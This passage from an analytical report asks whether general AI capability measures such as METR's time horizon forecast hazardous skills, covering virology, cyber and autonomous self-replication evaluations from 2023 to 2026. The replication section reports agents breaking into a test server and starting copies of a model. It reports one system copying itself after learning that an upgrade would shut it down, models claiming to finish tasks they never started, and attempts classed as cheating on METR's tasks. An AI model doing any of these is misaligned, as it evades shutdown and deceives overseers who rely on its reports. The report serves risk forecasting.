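The tasks in METR's suite that take under a minute are closer to VCT questions. Kwa and colleagues note that these tasks test knowledge a software engineer needs and require no agency. But the best time horizon was already several minutes when GPT-4 arrived, so further growth had to come from longer tasks, and the shortest ones had largely stopped affecting the measured horizon.

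METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) presents the time horizon partly as a way to explain the gap between knowledge and agency. Models had superhuman benchmark scores, but people commonly found that they weren't much help with daily work. Because the horizon was designed to capture what benchmarks leave out, it is an odd choice for predicting a benchmark score.

The two measures still rose together once both existed. The table uses METR's original horizons, SecureBio's VCT score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and TakeOverBench's VCT scores for the other models.

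| Model | Release | 50% horizon (minutes) | VCT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 30 | 34% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 41 | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 31% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 44% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 79 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 40 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 114 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 122 | 40% |
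| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 48% |

Across these nine models, the VCT score has a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the horizon and about 0.77 with the release date. Nine models are too few to tell whether the horizon adds any information beyond the release date.

Comparisons between pairs of models give mixed evidence that a longer time horizon goes with a higher virology score. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day, and o3 did better on both measures. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached a time horizon of about one hour, scored lower on virology than o1 had two months earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had three times the horizon of Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored only two points higher on virology. Some of the low scores might reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a related test about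 dangerous human pathogens.

### Would a measure of knowledge have done better?

If the VCT mostly tests knowledge, the obvious alternative to an indicator of agency is an indicator of knowledge. The best evidence comes from a study that tested 27 models ten times on each of eight biology benchmarks. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) covers models released between November 2022 and April 2025, which includes the periods before and after models passed experts on the VCT.

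Several models matched or beat experts on other difficult biology tests, which fits the idea that models' knowledge of biology was improving broadly. Telling models to reason step by step did little to improve their scores, although the extended reasoning built into o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually helped. SecureBio notes that models had outscored the median virologist before reasoning models appeared in the autumn of 2024. Both findings suggest that models passed the virologists more because of what they knew than because of how long they could work on a problem.

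Scores on broad knowledge tests can level off, however, and a new model that knows much more virology then scores about the same as the old one. Justen found plateaus well below 100% on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, and on the biology parts of two widely used multiple-choice tests. He suspects saturation and mistakes in the questions. A forecaster could have set an alarm at a score below the plateau, but would have had little reason to choose one score over another.

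The UK AI Security Institute's results are more encouraging. Models passed experts on its biology questions about half a year before they passed them on text troubleshooting, and reached the one-hour horizon eight or nine months after passing them on troubleshooting. But the troubleshooting questions are a subset of the Institute's biology and chemistry questions, so this partly compares a test with part of itself. Models passed experts on both the biology questions and the VCT around the beginning of 2024, so the biology questions gave no lead over the VCT. A biology knowledge test would have been roughly on time, which is better than a year late but would not have given advance warning.

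A broader index would not have helped in practice either. The Epoch Capabilities Index reflects knowledge, but Epoch AI introduced it only in 2025.

The VCT's own trend might have given a warning if anyone had been able to see it. Justen found that the best score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold over the 29 months he studied, ending with o3 at twice the expert score. The best model of late 2022 must therefore have scored less than half as well as the experts. If scores grew at a constant percentage rate from half the expert score to twice it, they passed the experts halfway through the period, in early 2024. If they rose in a straight line, they passed the experts a third of the way through, in the autumn of 2023. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in February 2024, close to the later estimate.

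This calculation uses o3's score, so nobody could have done it in 2023. It suggests that models' scores rose past the experts' fairly smoothly rather than in a sudden jump. A few VCT scores from early 2023 might have been enough to predict this, but SecureBio would have had to write the test about two years sooner.

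## Forecasts made from general ability, 2024 to 2026, and how they turned out

A new hazard test has no past scores to extrapolate, so several forecasters have based their predictions on general ability instead. The target dates for some of those predictions have now passed.

### A strong correlation with no dates in it

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether benchmarks presented as safety tests measure anything apart from general ability. It scores general ability using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results on which models differ most.

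They put the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The benchmarks covered mathematics, medicine, common sense and similar subjects. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. The first principal component, $PC_1$, is the resulting list of weights, and model $i$ gets the score

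$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

If there were only two benchmarks and their scores rose together, each would have a weight of about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. Calculated from the real data, this single score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.

Ren and colleagues then compared the general ability score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. The rank correlation was 87.5% for biology, 86.0% for cyber and 81.1% for chemistry. (The published figures are negative because the team reversed the WMDP scale so that a higher score means a safer model.) These correlations are about as strong as the 81.5% the researchers cite between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university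 entrance exams.

This is a bit less impressive than it sounds, because the models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and almost any knowledge test would put such a group in roughly the right order. An official tracking only the best few models might find a much weaker link.

Even a perfect correlation would say nothing about lead time. A rank correlation asks only whether the models come in the same order on both measures, and the calculation contains no dates. Here is an invented example, with an expert score of 50% on both hazard tests:

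| Model | General score | Hazard test A | Hazard test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 0 | 55% | 8% |
| 3 | 2 | 70% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 80% | 60% |

Both hazard tests have a rank correlation of 100% with the general score. An alarm set at a general score of 2 would sound after models surpass the experts on test A but before they surpass them on test B. Calculating the warning time requires knowing the general score at which the hazard arrives and how long models will take to reach it.

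Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, tracked the WMDP results about as well as the general score did (91.1% for biology). A developer knows its compute budget before the model exists, so compute could in principle provide an earlier warning than any test. Outsiders mostly can't use this measure, because companies no longer publish compute figures for most leading models.

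### The forecasts that DeepMind commissioned

For its 2024 paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, Google DeepMind hired eight superforecasters to predict when models would reach certain thresholds. Phuong (2024), a researcher at the company, described their answers in the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*. When asked in late 2023, the forecasters broadly agreed on short timelines. They gave 2025 or 2027 for some of Google's "critical capability levels", the points at which Google thinks a skill becomes exploitable for serious harm. The dates came from human judgement rather than a formula, so they test what well-informed people concluded from general progress and whatever else they considered.

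Phuong did not match levels to years, so the forecasts cannot be scored strictly. The cyber evidence suggests that a forecast of 2025 would have been somewhat early. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model reached the company's alert threshold for cyber, which is set below the critical level to give Google time to prepare, but did not reach the critical level itself. But the forecasts were about frontier models in general, and another company's model might have been further along. The UK AI Security Institute did see models complete their first expert-level cyber tasks in 2025.

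The forecast of 2025 for biology looks about right, though the forecasters may not have been asked about biology, since DeepMind's tests for it were still under development when the paper came out. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* records that OpenAI raised its own rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025. A model could reach "high" by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training in the field. Google has a similar level for models that help amateurs, but the two companies define and test their levels separately. The 2027 predictions are not due yet.

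Predictions like these may stay arguable even after the date has passed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says the company works with experts to estimate the cost of each step of a major cyber attack and how far AI could reduce it. Two careful teams could disagree about whether a model had reduced those costs enough to cross the threshold. Still, the superforecasters did not err as badly as the median respondent in the later virology survey, who expected a model to do after 2030 what one did in April 2025.

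Phuong also gave figures that show why a forecaster has to specify how much effort people will put into getting the best performance out of a model, which is called elicitation. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out two or three months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra and scored about 20% higher on most of DeepMind's hazard tests. The team then spent a few weeks on elicitation and gained roughly another 30%.

DeepMind also looked for a way to forecast from the hazard tests themselves. Its researchers tried to measure how much help a model needs to finish a task it can't yet do alone. For example, if a person picks the best of a model's eight suggestions for a step, that choice supplies up to three bits of information, since $\log_2 8 = 3$. If each new generation of models needs fewer bits, the models are getting closer to finishing the task alone, even while their pass rate stays at zero. Phuong hoped this measure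 would change smoothly enough to extrapolate to the date of the first success. If it does, officials would have less need for a general indicator.

### Six ways to predict a benchmark score

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, the most thorough published attempt to forecast specific skills. They compared six methods on past data, chose one, and used it to predict scores for the start of 2026.

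Pimpale and colleagues tried six methods of forecasting a model's benchmark score. Each method starts from either the model's release date or its training compute, and predicts the score directly or through one of two measures of general ability. One measure is the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores, as in *Safetywashing*. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

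The direct route fits an S-shaped curve, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the benchmark score and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$:

$$y = \sigma(ax + b)$$

The two-step route first fits a straight line from the input to the general score $z$, using only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. It then fits an S-shaped curve from the general score to the benchmark, using all the models:

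$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $y = \sigma(ecx + ed + f)$, which is the direct curve with $a = ec$ and $b = ed + f$. So a two-step forecast from the release date is still a calendar forecast, because it depends only on the date once the curves are fitted. The general score helps estimate the slope and the starting point because it lets the forecaster learn from models that were never at the frontier. It can't predict that a skill will depart from its trend unless someone sees the general score depart from its own trend and refits the curves.

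For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models from a public leaderboard that covers six benchmarks, including mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups. To predict each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, measured as root mean square error, where 0.10 is ten percentage points.

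| Route | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasting through the principal component, rather than from date alone, cut the error by about a third on data not used in the fit. This is evidence in favour of general measures. But the six benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and none tests agentic or hazardous capabilities. Some of the prediction windows were only two months long, and the results are noisy because each window contains few frontier models. With compute as the input, adding Elo made the forecast much worse, and it isn't obvious why Elo should help with one input and hurt with the other.

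The researchers used release date and Elo for the real forecasts. The principal component had done slightly better, but many leading models lack the benchmark results needed to calculate it, while nearly all have an Elo rating.

### The predictions for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores on three tests of AI agents. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix real bugs in software projects. Cybench, the only one of the three that tests a hazardous capability, consists of capture-the-flag exercises from professional competitions. RE-Bench contains open-ended research problems in machine learning, and a score of 1 means matching an expert's solution.

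They made two versions of the forecast because elicitation strongly affects how well agents perform. For the low version, they ran 17 models on the first two tests with simple software that offered a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and capped each run at 50 messages and two million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified this way, while the best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%. For the high version, they therefore added the best results from public leaderboards. RE-Bench had no such results, so they made only a low forecast for it, based on METR's scores for eight models.

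The actual scores below are the best ones that Epoch AI found for the end of 2025.

| Test | Low forecast | High forecast | Actual | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | About 3 months later than the high forecast |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | About 6 months earlier than the high forecast |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 | More than a year earlier than the low forecast |

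The last column roughly converts points to months. For Cybench, the high forecast was 66% in January 2026 and 90% around December. In log-odds, the scale on which the S-shaped curve is a straight line, the forecast rises from 0.66 to 2.20 over those eleven months. The actual score of 82% is 1.52 in log-odds, which the forecast would have reached in about July.

The forecast was useful for a security official, but its dates were too late. The best Cybench score at the start of 2025 was 35%, so the high forecast predicted about two thirds of the year's rise. Anyone who had planned safeguards for a score of 82% would have expected to need them in the summer of 2026, but would have needed them by December 2025.

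Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because they fitted them almost entirely to models that came before the new reasoning systems. That can't fully explain the pattern, since reasoning models are also good at programming, yet scores on SWE-bench Verified fell below the high forecast. Part of the difference may come from that test's ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of its problems are faulty, and counts 87% that at least one model has solved. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum of 100%, and a curve that levelled off at 90% would probably have given a lower forecast.

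Elicitation is another plausible cause. The high and low forecasts were 33 points apart on SWE-bench Verified but only 11 points apart on Cybench, and Pimpale and colleagues suspected that few people had yet tried hard to get good Cybench scores. If more people tried during 2025, scores would have risen faster than the models improved. Another possibility is that hacking skill grew faster than general ability. The result for one benchmark fits either explanation, but only the second would mean that the general measure had stopped tracking the hazard.

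The forecast missed by the most on RE-Bench, but this comparison is also the least fair, because the forecast assumed little elicitation and the actual score is the best result Epoch AI could find, from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. The forecast put a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The true date fell inside that interval, but a range of nearly eight years would have been of little use to an official. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reported in May that o4-mini, given 32 hours in total, had already beaten the median human expert on five tasks.

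### How people did on the same questions

AI Digest also asked 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals or followers of the field, to make forecasts for 2025. Their median forecasts were 88% for SWE-bench Verified and 62% for Cybench, very close to the formula's high forecasts. They did much better on RE-Bench, with a median of 1.1.

Based on respondents' reasons, Epoch AI suggests that the Cybench forecast was low because some respondents didn't extrapolate from earlier scores and others thought companies would avoid publishing strong hacking results. Neither reason applies to the formula, which did extrapolate and didn't account for what companies would publish. Its forecast was also too low, by nearly as much, so the trend itself seems to have been a poor guide.

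In the same survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cyber rating from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same step for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for biology and related weapons risks from medium to high. OpenAI raised all three. Respondents expected AI to get much better at coding and computer use, and they applied that expectation to the two hazards that depend on those skills. Many doubted that a model could really help non-experts in biology. Respondents as a group forecast general progress well but missed the hazard that depends least on agency, which fits the virology record.

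### The same growth at different levels

METR's time horizon comes mostly from software tasks, so an official who wants to use it for other hazards has to know whether it applies to other kinds of task. In 2025 METR estimated horizons in nine domains, including mathematics contests, video understanding and self-driving cars, and reported similar exponential trends at different absolute levels. Several domains had horizons close to that for software, but in an early version of the analysis the horizon for operating a computer through its graphical interface was about 100 times shorter. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that some skills have much longer horizons, since models can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

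If the horizons in two domains grow at the same rate, one trails the other by a fixed number of months. Suppose a hazard arrives when the horizon in its own domain reaches one hour, and the warning is issued when the software horizon reaches one hour. The warning time is then the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the two horizons.

| Horizon in the hazard's domain | Software horizon when the hazard arrives | Lead if horizons double every 7 months | Lead if they double every 131 days |
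|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times shorter than software | 100 hours | +47 months | +29 months |
| 10 times shorter | 10 hours | +23 months | +14 months |
| Equal | 1 hour | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times longer | 6 minutes | −23 months | −14 months |

The same alarm could come almost four years early or two years late, depending on a ratio that the software chart doesn't show and that has to be found by measuring the hazard's domain directly. This weakens the case for watching only a general measure. Still, if growth rates in the two domains match, one careful measurement would be enough to convert the software trend into a forecast for the hazard, which is much less work than testing every new model.

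Computer use offers a crude check on forecasts from general ability. The simple tasks in the OSWorld benchmark take people a median of about 112 seconds. In mid-2025 the software horizon was around an hour and a half. If the computer-use horizon was 100 times shorter, it was about 54 seconds, and models should have failed more than half the tasks. The best score at about that time was a little over 40%. By November the software horizon was almost five hours. The same ratio gives a computer-use horizon of about three minutes, so models should have passed most tasks. Epoch AI puts the best score at the end of the year at 72.6%, about level with people.

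This suggests that a gap measured once can stay useful for at least half a year. It also shows that a very short horizon does not guarantee a long wait, because the wait depends on how long the relevant tasks are. A hazard made up of two-minute steps could arrive while the horizon in its domain is still very short. However, none of the nine domains was a hazard, and the gap stays fixed only if growth rates stay the same. Intensive training on one hazardous skill could shrink the gap without any change in the software chart. Finding out whether that has happened in cyber requires measuring horizons on cyber tasks.

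### The indicator has to be forecast too

Anyone who wants more warning than the rule provides has to predict when the alarm will sound, and even good forecasters have struggled with that. Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was just under five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours.

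This forecast was close to a plain extrapolation. The time horizon would have grown from Claude Opus 4.5's level to about 26 hours by the end of 2026 at METR's doubling time from before the January revision. Models on a path to 24 hours in December would have reached 12 hours around mid-July.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February. A correction two weeks later put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, roughly five months ahead of that path. Cotra concluded within weeks that the forecast had been too low. But the old trend might still have been right, because its prediction of about six and a half hours for early February is within the measurement's wide 95% interval.

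Even if an official had known exactly which horizon a hazard requires, a plan built on the January forecast would have been five months late, because an error in forecasting the indicator carries over to the forecast of the hazard. The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues suggests that forecasting the indicator adds less error over short periods. Their typical error in predicting a benchmark was 0.068 when they knew a model's principal component score and 0.082 when they also had to predict that score from the date. (The comparison is loose, because the first figure covers all models and the second only frontier ones.) Their windows were short, however, and errors in a growth rate build up over time.

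Some forecasters have begun to rely on other indicators as well. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which predicts when AI will be able to automate coding, added estimates of coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers. It treats the level of uplift that corresponds to full automation as much less uncertain than the corresponding time horizon. It also estimates that progress has run at about 70% to 90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, so not all forecasts have underestimated progress.

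METR's tasks also gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so nobody could use them to tell with confidence whether a model had reached the 24 hours in Cotra's forecast.

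## Autonomous replication, 2023 to 2026: from partial tasks to complete runs

Copying a language model onto another machine is mostly ordinary software work, such as moving files, installing packages, starting a server and fixing whatever breaks. The time horizon should therefore have a better chance of predicting this capability than it had with virology. Its success depends on what counts as replication. Since 2023 evaluators have tested isolated steps, copying on machines prepared for the purpose, and complete runs that start with a break-in.

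### The first tests

ARC Evals, the team that became METR, ran the first tests in 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could make money, spend it on computing power, install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new machines, and change course when a plan failed. They built three agents on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. An easy task was to find a password in a file system, and a harder one was to set up an open language model on a rented server.

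Kinniment and colleagues tested the agents on 12 tasks, all chosen to be easier than real replication, and the agents finished only the easiest ones. Human overseers overrode the agents' refusals because the aim was to measure ability rather than willingness. The team concluded that these agents were far from replicating, but warned that the tests could not rule out replication by the next generation of models.

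Google DeepMind ran similar tests of "self-proliferation" in 2024. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares the tasks that different evaluators used. In DeepMind's, a model had to get into a cloud account, start a machine there, and install a small open model and a simple agent on it. Gemini 1.0 completed few of the key steps. OpenAI reported similar results for o1 in December 2024 and for o3-mini two months later.

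### The Fudan claim

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open models had already replicated themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). The team told each model to copy itself on the local device, and counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five of ten. With so few trials, the 95% intervals for the success rates are 60% to 98% for Qwen and 24% to 76% for Llama.

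The team's follow-up in March 2025 tested 32 systems, and 11 of them copied themselves at least once in ten trials. This time the agent first had to get a second machine by logging in to a service with credentials the researchers supplied. Success correlated at 0.69 with the models' scores on LiveBench, a broad test of general ability, and no model with an average score of 39 or less succeeded.

These results seem to conflict with those of OpenAI and DeepMind, whose models were stronger. Pan and colleagues think the companies failed to draw out their models' full abilities. They suspect the agent software was the cause, but the companies had not described it in enough detail for anyone to check. That may be part of the explanation, but the Fudan task was also easier in important ways. The agent's code and weights sat together in one project folder, and the agent didn't have to earn money,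 break into anything or avoid being noticed. The Fudan models showed a real ability, but it was only a small part of what ARC Evals had meant by replication.

### RepliBench

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a much broader test. It divides replication into four domains: obtaining model weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining resources such as money and computing power, and persisting on those computers without coming back under human control. The domains contain 86 tasks in 20 families, though AISI's summary also gives the total as 65.

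AISI tested seven models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of 9 of them. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so it is a generous measure. A model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts scores 52%.

Models did well at renting computers and badly at setting up copies that would keep running. They failed completely at faking an identity check. Some models also reported finishing tasks they had not started, or skipped parts that seemed unethical, so a low score didn't always mean a lack of skill.

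The UK AI Security Institute later published success rates over time for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The Institute's success rates on ordinary software tasks of an hour or more also rose, from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. These few figures aren't enough to tell which rose first.

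A model can score well on each separate step and still be unlikely to finish the whole sequence, because the chances of error compound. AISI therefore treats failure on the component tasks as evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't treat success on all of them as proof that it can.

### Palisade's complete runs

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence in May 2026 (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Given one prompt and no further help, a model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a language model onto it and get the copy running. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

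The table's success rates exclude refusals, as the paper's do. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small samples, and the horizons come from METR's revised data.

| Model | Release | Runs (refusals) | Complete runs | 95% interval | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 (0) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2–18% | 1 h 41 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 (3) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0–8% | 3 h 34 min |
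| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 (42) | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0–4% | None published |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 (6) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 8–31% | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 (4) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 65–90% | 11 h 59 min |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 (46) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 20–50% | 5 h 42 min |

The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be chance. Refusals affect GPT-5.4's result more, because it declined more than half of its runs. If refusals counted as failures, its success rate would fall to 15% and Opus 4.6's to just under 73%.

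Air and colleagues had these six models install Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, rather than copy themselves, because the models' developers keep the weights on their own servers. Only the open models in the study replicated in the strict sense of copying themselves. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%) and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48 (33%). These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the open models could hand the copying over to a second agent with a fresh memory.

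### Did the time horizon move first?

The horizon was already rising in 2025, but its unusually large rise came with Opus 4.6, the same model that showed the jump in replication. At a doubling time of 131 days, Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes would have grown to just under 8 hours by early February 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, according to METR's corrected estimate of 3 March. METR published its first, higher estimate on 20 February, about two weeks after the model's release, so a warning rule based on unusual rises in the horizon would have triggered after the jump. It would still have triggered eleven weeks before Palisade published its results. An official might have found it useful to learn about an existing model sooner, but this would not have been advance warning.

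Even the simultaneous rise is somewhat doubtful. On METR's private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the earlier trend. If the private tasks give the better estimate, replication success rose fivefold without an unusual rise in the general measure. (The Opus 4.5 figure predates the March correction and is probably slightly too high.)

The calendar baseline would also have missed the jump. Extending the line from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 by release date, on a log-odds scale, gives a success rate of about 24% for a model released in early February. Plotting the same two results against horizon instead, and using Opus 4.6's actual horizon of 12 hours, gives about 31%. The true rate was 81%. Both estimates are very rough because they depend on only eight successful runs in total, but knowing the horizon would have reduced the error only slightly, from about 57 to 50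 percentage points.

The horizon does better at ranking models. GPT-5.4 came out a month after Opus 4.6 with half its horizon, and it completed far fewer runs. A forecast from release date alone would have put GPT-5.4 slightly ahead. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 have similar horizons, and their success rates of 16% and 33% could differ by chance. If refusals count as failures, the rates are 14% and 15%.

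GPT-5 fits the pattern less well. It had twice the horizon of Opus 4 but never completed a run, though Opus 4's two successes are weak evidence of a difference. GPT-5.1 also failed in all 85 of its runs, while Opus 4.5, released the same month, succeeded in 6 of 37, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance. METR measured only a coding variant of GPT-5.1, which had a somewhat shorter horizon than Opus 4.5, with a wide, overlapping interval. The difference in horizon may explain the gap, or Anthropic's models may simply have been better at this kind of task.

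### How the answer changes with the event

The table shows the approximate number of months between the release of the alarm model and the release of the first model known to make each jump. The alarms use METR's original horizons. The AISI series doesn't name its models, so the table uses mid-July for "summer 2025".

| Event | First known model | 1-hour alarm (o3) | 2-hour alarm (GPT-5) | 4-hour alarm (Opus 4.5) |
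|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying on a prepared machine in half of trials | Llama 3.1 70B, July 2024 | −9 | −12 | −16 |
| Pass@10 above 50% on 15 of 20 RepliBench families | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | −2 | −5 | −9 |
| Any complete run | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | +1 | −3 | −6 |
| Over 60% on 11 RepliBench families | Unnamed, summer 2025 | +3 | −1 | −4 |
| Complete runs more than half the time | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | +10 | +6 | +2 |

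The one-hour alarm would have gone off nine months after the Fudan task and ten months before reliable complete runs. In this case, the warning time depends more on which event is used than on the alarm level.

Some of the dates are probably also too late. The Fudan team mainly tested open models, since a system that depends on a company's server can't make an independent copy of itself. Stronger closed models might have managed the equivalent task earlier. Palisade did not test GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025 with a horizon of over six and a half hours. If that model could have completed most of its runs in Palisade's test, the leads in the bottom row would shrink by about two months, and the four-hour alarm would give almost no warning.

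The last row probably matters most to an official, because a model that can finish the whole sequence is closer to causing harm than one that can do the parts. The one-hour alarm gave ten months' warning there, but that lead is useful only if someone had a reason to connect a one-hour horizon with replication. METR's assessment at the time suggests a higher threshold. In November 2025, METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged the model a low risk for "rogue replication". (OpenAI reviewed and approved the published text.) That judgement concerned replication in the real world, so Palisade's later results on easy targets don't contradict it. But an official guided by METR's judgement would have set the alarm above 2 hours 42 minutes. A four-hour alarm gave ten weeks' warning, or about seven weeks counting from the day METR published Opus 4.5's horizon.

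An alarm set at a horizon of eight hours would have given no advance warning, because Opus 4.6 would have triggered it. Much longer horizons were difficult to measure. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classed as cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

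### Is replication really the best case for a general measure?

The ranking of models in Palisade's experiment and the correlation with general ability in the Fudan data both fit the shared-bottleneck argument fairly well.

The Fudan results also pose a problem for using time horizons as a warning. METR put Qwen2.5-72B's 50% horizon at about five minutes and its 80% horizon at under a minute. Taken literally, those figures imply that the model should succeed nine times in ten only on tasks that take a person well under a minute. Yet it succeeded nine times in ten at copying itself, which took up to about 30 steps of planning and action. The Fudan team had designed its agent software to make models plan several steps ahead, which may have helped, and nobody has published how long the task takes a person. Still, the mismatch is large enough to suggest that a short horizon is poor evidence that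 a model can't copy itself when someone has prepared the machine.

Palisade's step-by-step results raise a different difficulty. The table gives the share of non-refusing runs that got at least as far as each step.

| Model | Full control of the target | Weights copied | Server started | Copy answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
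| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |

All six models were already very good at breaking into the easy target, so the differences between them came almost entirely from the ordinary software work. For Anthropic's models, the big improvement in copying the weights came between May and November 2025. The jump in February 2026 was mostly in the last step, getting a working copy after starting the server. Opus 4.5 did this in 23% of the runs where it had started the server (6 of 26), and Opus 4.6 did it in 85% (29 of 34).

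One obstacle held Opus 4.5 back, and the next model mostly overcame it. If the jump had come from slightly better reliability at every step, one would expect a different pattern. A broad average can't show that a model is one step short of finishing a particular task. Someone running Palisade's test in November 2025 would have seen this immediately, and could reasonably have expected complete runs to become common soon. Partial scores on the hazard test itself might have given a better warning than the time horizon, though only by about ten weeks, and nobody had published such scores then.

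Replication outside a laboratory also involves work that is not much like software engineering. The identity check that every model failed in RepliBench depended partly on making convincing images, and AISI expected better image generators to raise the score. Such generators could remove an obstacle to replication without changing METR's time horizon.

### Easy targets and explicit instructions

Palisade's main target had one simple flaw and none of the defences a real company would normally have. It also stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The model was told which machine to attack, and that machine had the expensive graphics processors needed to run the copy. An 81% success rate under these conditions is weak evidence of the rate against a defended network, where people could notice the intrusion and shut the copy down. The UK AI Security Institute likewise judged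 in its trends report that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions, despite scoring over 60%.

All of these scores measure what models can do when someone tells them to. The Institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Pan and colleagues describe a system that copied itself without an explicit instruction to replicate, after reading that an upgrade would shut it down. But they had asked it to keep the system running and preserve its processes during the upgrade, so copying itself was arguably a way of following those instructions.

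Companies now give replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases. A warning about replication would therefore have had less effect in 2026 than in 2023, even if it had come in time.

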